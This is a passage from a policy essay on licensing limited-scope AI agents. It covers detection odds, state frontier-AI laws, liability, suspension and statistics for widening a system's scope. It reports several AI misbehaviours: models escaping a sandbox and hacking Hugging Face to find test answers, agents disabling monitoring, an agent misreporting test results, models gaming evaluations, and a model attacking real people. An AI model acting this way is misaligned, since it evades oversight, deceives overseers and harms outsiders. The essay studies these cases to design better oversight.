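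Making the firm give up its profit from the breach adds surprisingly little when detection is rare. If *p* is the chance of detection, *G* the gain and *F* the fine, the breach then pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose a firm breaches its license whenever it expects to profit. With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, it would breach for any gain above $100,000. Making it give up the profit as well would raise that threshold only to about $111,000. Without a fine, giving up the profit would never deter the firm unless detection were certain, because at worst it would break even.

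Real firms also care about their reputation, and courts often impose less than the maximum fine. In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. Research on crime suggests that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty, although executives who take legal advice and calculate the risks may follow the formula more closely than burglars do.

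### Who holds the logs

The bookkeeping agent leaves records in several places. The model's supplier may have the agent's inputs and outputs, and the software company may have a log of the tools it used. The accounting firm has the bookkeeper's approvals, and the bank has the payment records. None of the four has all the records, and all except the bank might lose business by reporting a breach.

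A license could require each holder to keep certain records and show them to an inspector. Without that condition, a regulator may need other legal powers to get the records. For example, the California attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

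A regulator can recognize many breaches without reading private conversations. The gateway's log would show a $900 payment or a supplier who isn't on the list, and pharmacy records would show whether Doctronic's AI had renewed a forbidden drug. A license number on every payment would also help the bank recognize the agent, much as a decal helps police recognize a novice driver, but an unlicensed agent could leave the number off.

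These records won't show that the bookkeeper asked the agent for tax advice, since that breach appears only in the conversation. In 2024 Anthropic described a tool called Clio, in which a model summarizes conversations, removes private details and groups them by topic for staff to study. A regulator could use a similar tool to learn that many users of a bookkeeping product were asking about tax. It would probably miss one firm's questions, because Clio leaves out very small groups to protect privacy.

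Inspectors could also pose as customers and ask the agent for tax advice themselves, which would expose nobody's accounts. For what remains, an auditor bound by confidentiality could read a random sample. If 1 in 1,000 sessions is out of scope, a sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

That would be enough to deter the payroll scheme in the example, provided the auditor recognized the breach and reported it to the regulator.

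### A breach the victim noticed first

The company running an AI system is best placed to see what it does, but its monitoring can fail even in serious cases. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep them off the open internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

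OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company should therefore keep its logs where the agent can't change them, for the same reason that permission software should be outside the model.

Hugging Face could report the break-in because it was the victim and had its own security staff. Many out-of-scope uses have no victim so able to notice and report them. For example, a client who gets plausible but wrong tax advice may not notice for years.

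### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the most capable models. The table is based on AGORA's unofficial copy of the California law, *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and law firms' summaries, including Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

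| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
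| Whistleblower rules | For certain safety staff | None | Broader, with an anonymous channel |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million |

These laws require developers to report and publish information, but they do not license uses. In California and New York, a developer must publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions, but no official approves them. An accounting firm that ignored the restrictions would not break either state's law, though it might break its contract.

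New York's law looks the most like a license, but it is closer to a business registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

The developer's own framework may matter more, because under the New York law the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to follow the framework it published. A voluntary promise about catastrophic risk can therefore become enforceable, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. If it later weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

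*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving the government power to check what they say. This makes sense for risks that officials don't yet understand well, but it depends on the government getting enough information to check.

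### Reports, whistleblowers and audits

Incident reports are cheap for the state, but the definition of an incident determines what it learns. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident involves one of the following:

- death or injury after someone gets at a model's weights without permission, or after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
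- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face hack did not meet this threshold. The deception clause also excludes tests designed to bring out deception. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not have helped. A license for limited uses would need a much lower threshold, such as any payment over the cap, because small breaches are warnings of larger ones.

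The public learns even less than the state because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more, but it also keeps customers from avoiding a product with a bad record.

Whistleblowers can expose what a company has left out of its reports. According to Latham & Watkins, SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer in another department who discovered a problem might not be protected. The protection also wouldn't cover a bookkeeper at an accounting firm, who doesn't work for the developer but is the person most likely to know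 about a payroll scheme.

Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process for employees and to send monthly updates to any employee who files a report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must also give officers and directors a quarterly summary, which makes it harder for them to claim they weren't told.

Outside audits can detect breaches without an employee having to risk reporting them. Under Illinois law, an auditor will check each year from 2028 whether a large developer complies with it and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety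 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). But the developer hires the auditor, who may want to keep the client.

A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Under the Illinois law, even a good auditor would examine the developer's safety practices and have little reason to ask how an accounting firm used the model.

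### Enforcement so far

At least one company has been publicly accused of breaching California's law. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The dispute was partly about the framework's wording, and such disputes are predictable when a company writes the rules it has to follow.

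The Hugging Face hack led to a stronger response, although SB 53 didn't require the company to report it. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Boone, the suit alleges deception and public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the public. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

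No fine under SB 53 had been reported by early December 2026, and the other two laws were not yet in force. The California suit suggests that general law can cover conduct that a reporting law's definitions leave out. But a lawsuit can take years, and a company can't know in advance what a court will call a nuisance. A license could at least state the limit and the penalty beforehand.

### Developer, deployer or user

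Fines go to the state, so a client who loses money has to seek compensation separately. Suppose the furniture wholesaler loses $30,000 after its bookkeeping agent does something the license doesn't allow. The table gives likely starting points for a claim, although courts have decided few cases of this kind.

| What happened | Whom the wholesaler might sue | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The accounting firm had the agent run payroll | The accounting firm | It chose the forbidden use |
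| A bookkeeper used the agent to pay a friend | The bookkeeper, and perhaps the firm | The firm should have supervised its employee |
| The gateway let through a $30,000 payment | The software company | Its product didn't enforce the limit it was sold with |
| The agent exploited a flaw to get around the gateway | The model's developer, the software company or the firm | Each might have foreseen or prevented it |

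The last case is the hardest, because each company can blame another. New York's law expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible. A California law in force since January 2026 bars the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't settle which company should pay.

Much will depend on what each company could have foreseen. California argues that OpenAI's poor security practices made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). That argument will get easier to make against every developer as more companies publish reports of agents evading their limits, as Anthropic did in October.

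Putting all the liability on the developer would encourage safer models but give an accounting firm less reason to supervise its agent. If the firm bore all the liability, the developer would have little reason to fix a flaw that only it can see. A sensible rule would make the license holder compensate the client first and then let the holder recover money from whoever caused the breach, so the client would not have to work out which company's software failed. The license could also require insurance in case the holder couldn't pay.

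The law can also penalize missing logs. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. The directive compensates only individuals, so a furniture wholesaler could not use it. A license could extend the same presumption to claims by business clients, giving companies much less reason to delete logs.

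### Suspending a system people rely on

Suspension is the strongest penalty in the deterrence calculation, but only if the firm believes the regulator will use it. Let *q* be the chance that the regulator actually suspends a firm it has caught, and *L* the profit the firm would lose:

expected penalty = *p* × (*F* + *q* × *L*)

In the payroll example, with a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty rises to $280,000 if the regulator responds to every breach it detects with a suspension. If it does so for only one in ten detected breaches, the expected penalty drops to $118,000, only slightly more than with the fine alone.

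A regulator may hesitate to suspend an AI system's license because the suspension would hurt people who did nothing wrong. An accounting firm can hire temporary bookkeepers, but a rural clinic that uses AI because it has no doctor can't easily replace the system. The more people depend on a system, the less its owner may need to fear suspension, even though a breach could also harm more people.

Smaller suspensions are easier to carry out. A regulator could stop the company from taking new customers, remove the one tool involved in the breach, or require human approval again. California's freeway ban on Waymo, for example, let the cars keep serving city streets. For Ruth, the patient with high blood pressure, a clinic's AI might lose its authority to change the dose but still recommend renewals of her current drug for a doctor to approve.

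US regulators deal with a similar problem when a bank fails. They often arrange for a healthy bank to take over the failed bank's accounts, sometimes over a weekend, so that customers can reach their money on Monday. An AI license could require the holder to name a replacement service in advance and test the switch every year. The replacement should run on a different underlying model, because the fault that caused the suspension might otherwise affect both.

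## How much evidence should widen a system's scope?

A company whose AI system works under limits will eventually ask the regulator to loosen those limits because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has prepared 1,000 payments without seriously harming a client. An agent that did serious harm once every 400 payments on average would still have about an 8% chance of producing that record.

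### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of serious harm in one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

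*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

| Cases without serious harm | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

Utah now requires 250 reviewed prescriptions in each drug group before Doctronic's AI can renew those drugs by itself. Even if none of the 250 caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as three in 250 (the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/*n* for *n* cases). One harmful case raises that bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a company trying to show a rate no higher than one in 10,000 would need roughly 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

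Surgeons have made the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on the series.

The true rate may be far below the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the zero count with whatever else is known, and warns that using a cautious 95% bound can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a regulator that compared the AI's worst plausible harm rate with doctors' average rate might keep patients from using the AI even if it were safer.

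### 275 million miles

Road deaths are so rare that showing a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver can take hundreds of millions of miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

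Injuries are easier to study because they are more common, with human drivers causing 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a system's injury rate is below the human rate. Waymo passed that distance long ago. A car that completed only California's 50,000 test miles without injuring anyone could still have an injury rate 78 times the human rate.

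Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety, and they call for new test methods and for rules designed to change as evidence arrives.

### When a clean record overstates safety

The rule of three requires independent cases with a constant chance of harm (O'Reilly, *Statistics for Business*). Similarly, Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, points out that the miles calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). A supervised trial can break these assumptions in several ways, most of which make the system look safer than it is.

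Cases often come in groups. If the agent misreads one timber supplier's invoices, it will probably misread the next fifty from the same supplier. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* measures how alike its cases are, from 0 to 1. With 20 suppliers, 50 invoices each and an *r* of only 0.1, the 1,000 cases provide about as much evidence as 170 independent ones.

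A company may also start with easy cases, which is sensible for safety but leaves little evidence about hard ones. Some harms are discovered only after the trial ends, and reviewers miss others. If only a share *d* of harms is recorded, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *d* × *p*)ⁿ, and the bound rises to 3/(*d* × *n*). The table uses invented figures to show how each problem changes the 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean cases.

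| Problem | Assumption | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cases are alike | 20 suppliers with 50 invoices each | 1.8% |
| Easy cases dominate | Only 20 of the 1,000 are hard | 14% for the hard ones |
| Harms appear late | A third appear before the trial ends | 0.9% |
| Reviewers miss errors | They notice 60% | 0.5% |

These problems can combine. If a third of harms appear in time and reviewers notice 60% of those, the bound is 1.5%, five times the original figure. Collecting more cases of the same kind won't fix this unless the regulator knows roughly how much the record is missing. The regulator could estimate this by slipping known errors into the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

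Records of human driving are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of road injuries and 60% of crashes may go unreported, so a comparison that doesn't adjust for this can make the machine look less safe relative to human drivers than it is.

### From one scope to the next

A clean record applies only to the kind of case it contains. The agent's 1,000 supplier payments include no payroll, so for payroll *n* is zero and the rule gives no useful limit. Some skills will carry over, such as matching a name to a bank account, but the record doesn't test whether the agent can calculate an employee's tax. Waymo had the same problem when it moved from city streets to freeways.

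How much of an agent's record still applies depends on what the company wants to change. Adding a second furniture wholesaler with similar invoices changes little. Raising the payment limit from $500 to $5,000 keeps the task the same but makes each mistake up to ten times as expensive. With a 0.3% upper bound on the error rate, the expected loss could be as high as $1.50 per payment under the old limit and $15 under the new one. The agent would need 10,000 clean cases instead of 1,000 to bring that back to $1.50. The higher limit would also attract more determined fraudsters, who may not have appeared in the earlier cases.

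Removing the bookkeeper's approval is a different sort of change, because the record so far comes from the agent and the bookkeeper working together. If the bookkeeper stopped a forged invoice that the agent would have paid, the regulator should count that as a failure when deciding whether the agent can work alone, even though it did no harm.

### Where the driver analogy fails

Graduated licensing is based on the assumption that the holder changes. Teenagers grow up while they hold a provisional license, which may explain some of the fall in their crashes, even if much of it comes from driving less. A deployed model may not learn from its cases. Its weights usually stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, so after a year of bookkeeping it may make the same mistakes as on the first day. Some products keep notes from earlier work, which can help, but a false note can cause errors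 for months. The supervised period for an AI system is therefore mostly for measurement, and its length should depend on how much the regulator needs to measure.

An update can make the measurement out of date, because a new model may be better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled well.

Copies of an AI system also share its flaws. Suppose an agent pays the wrong person whenever an invoice has an unusual layout that occurs once in 10,000 invoices. A bookkeeper with the same flaw who handles 100 invoices a day would make the mistake about once every hundred working days. If 1,000 firms each gave the agent 100 invoices a day, the agent would make it about ten times a day, and a criminal who discovered the layout could use it against all 1,000 firms at once.

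But the same firms could collect 30,000 cases in less than eight hours, more than any human novice could collect in years. Developers can also run a thousand copies on difficult test cases that would be too dangerous to give a learner, and rerun old cases on a new version before releasing it.

Pooling firms' records helps most with failures that a single user would rarely see. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. At that rate, a programmer with 50 sessions would have a 36% chance of never seeing such a case. The sessions came from a public collection and from the research group's own work, so the 2% may not hold for other users. A regulator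 could combine firms' records only if the firms used the same version of a system in similar ways and were willing to share their failures.

### Updates and change control plans

If every update ended a license, companies would have a reason to leave known faults in place. The FDA lets medical device makers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's current guidance on these plans for AI and replaced a version from December 2024.

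Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes three main parts of a plan. The company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without a new application each time, but other changes may still need one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

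For example, the maker of software that looks for lung lesions could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the update only if the new version found at least as many lesions as the old one. The maker could not use the plan to widen the software's scope to diagnosing heart disease, because planned changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

Most makers of AI devices did not use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. To use one, a company has to know its next changes early enough to describe them, which is easier for a lesion detector than for a product built on another company's language model.

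The FDA has not yet decided how to handle such products. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, it proposed assessing competence partly as medical training does, with benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical use. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the FDA would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not the underlying model alone. The agency also acknowledged that the range of possible inputs may be too large for representative testing, and that device makers often know little about the models they buy.

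*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the paper includes the idea of a master file for the underlying model. This would let the model's developer give the FDA confidential details without sharing them with the device maker. Monitoring after sale might also have to cover the underlying model, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*. None of this is formal guidance yet. The FDA plans to draft guidance in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and to finish separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

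The bookkeeping license now lapses whenever the model changes. It could instead let the software company agree in advance to test each new model on 5,000 old invoices and a set of attempted frauds, and install it only if it reached a stated score. This would work only if the model's supplier announced its updates and kept the old version available during the test. Extending the system to payroll would still require a new license.

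### Systems that recognize a test

AI systems can behave differently when they recognize a test, just as people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. In 2026, researchers found this in many models. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

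A model's ability to recognize a test matters mainly if it changes the model's behavior. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its own safety audits and found that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

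In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice began the prompt with a line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the older Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference.

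Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. The two experiments may be compatible, because the line peralice added also hinted at the test's purpose.

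A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a British government evaluation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

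A supervised period improves on a laboratory test because the clients and invoices are real. But the bookkeeping agent must request approval for every payment, so it has good reason to infer that someone is checking. If it were five times as likely to do harm when it expected no check, which is the ratio the Fable 5.2 figures would suggest for shortcuts, a bound of 0.3% would rise to 1.5% as soon as the approvals stopped.

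The regulator can reduce this difference by changing as little as possible in what the agent sees. For example, the agent could keep submitting payments through the same tool after the firm stops reviewing most of them, and an auditor could check a random sample later. Bad behavior during the trial should count in full, even if the agent wrote that it thought the situation was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend the same for evaluations. Good behavior should count for less until the regulator has compared it with the agent's behavior when review is rare.

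### Rules for widening and narrowing

Existing schemes widen or narrow a system's scope by four kinds of rule.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The two-year provisional license in the Clinical AI Services Act | The system may do very little in that time |
| Number of cases | California's 50,000 test miles | Easy cases count as much as hard ones |
| Results | Legion's requirement of over 98% agreement with doctors | The reviewers may miss errors |
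| Narrowing after an incident | Nolla's return to full review after a severe injury | The company has a reason to hide incidents |

Time in use is a poor measure of a software system's competence, but some harms take time to appear. An accountant may not discover a wrong ledger entry from March until preparing the annual tax return. A bookkeeping license should therefore not widen until the agent has worked through at least one tax season, however many entries it completes in the first week.

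If a license widens after a set number of clean cases, it needs a rule for handling failures. Suppose it widens after 250 clean cases in a row, and the count restarts after each harm. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of cases will take about 1,130 cases on average to reach 250, and will harm about 11 clients along the way. Any agent will pass eventually if the company can keep trying, so the regulator should judge the whole record, or require a substantial fix and a new test before the count restarts.

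Strict thresholds also reject good systems. An agent that harms one client in 30,000 has a third of the harm rate allowed by a target of one in 10,000, yet it has only a 37% chance of passing a trial that requires 30,000 cases without harm. A longer, more expensive trial of 47,400 cases that allows one harm raises its chance of passing to 53%, while an agent that only just meets the target still passes about 5% of the time.

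The size of the next stage matters as much as the pass mark. If a system has handled *n* cases without serious harm, the upper bound on the expected number of serious harms in the next *m* cases is 3*m*/*n*. After 1,000 clean cases, that is three harms in the next 1,000 cases, but 3,000 in the next million. A regulator could widen access in steps, doubling or tripling the number of cases each time, and stop much sooner if the early record proved misleading. A product with many users would move through the steps quickly.

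A rule for narrowing has to allow for chance too. An agent that meets the target of one harm per 10,000 payments and handles 100,000 payments a month will cause about ten harms a month. If any one of them restored full review, the agent would never work alone. The regulator could set the alarm at 18 harms a month, which the agent would reach by chance about once in six years. If its harm rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about 70% of months. Deaths and deliberate evasion of controls should have a separate rule, under which one case is enough to narrow the agent's scope.

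Once the limits are back, another period without incidents is little reason to lift them unless someone has found the cause. After incidents with a new model in 2026, OpenAI stopped using it internally, turned the observed failures into new tests and rebuilt its safeguards. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. A regulator could require the software company to do the same before restoring the bookkeeping agent's powers, and hold back some of the new tests so that the company couldn't train the agent to pass them. The regulator should also get incident counts from the bank and the firm's clients, not only from the software company.
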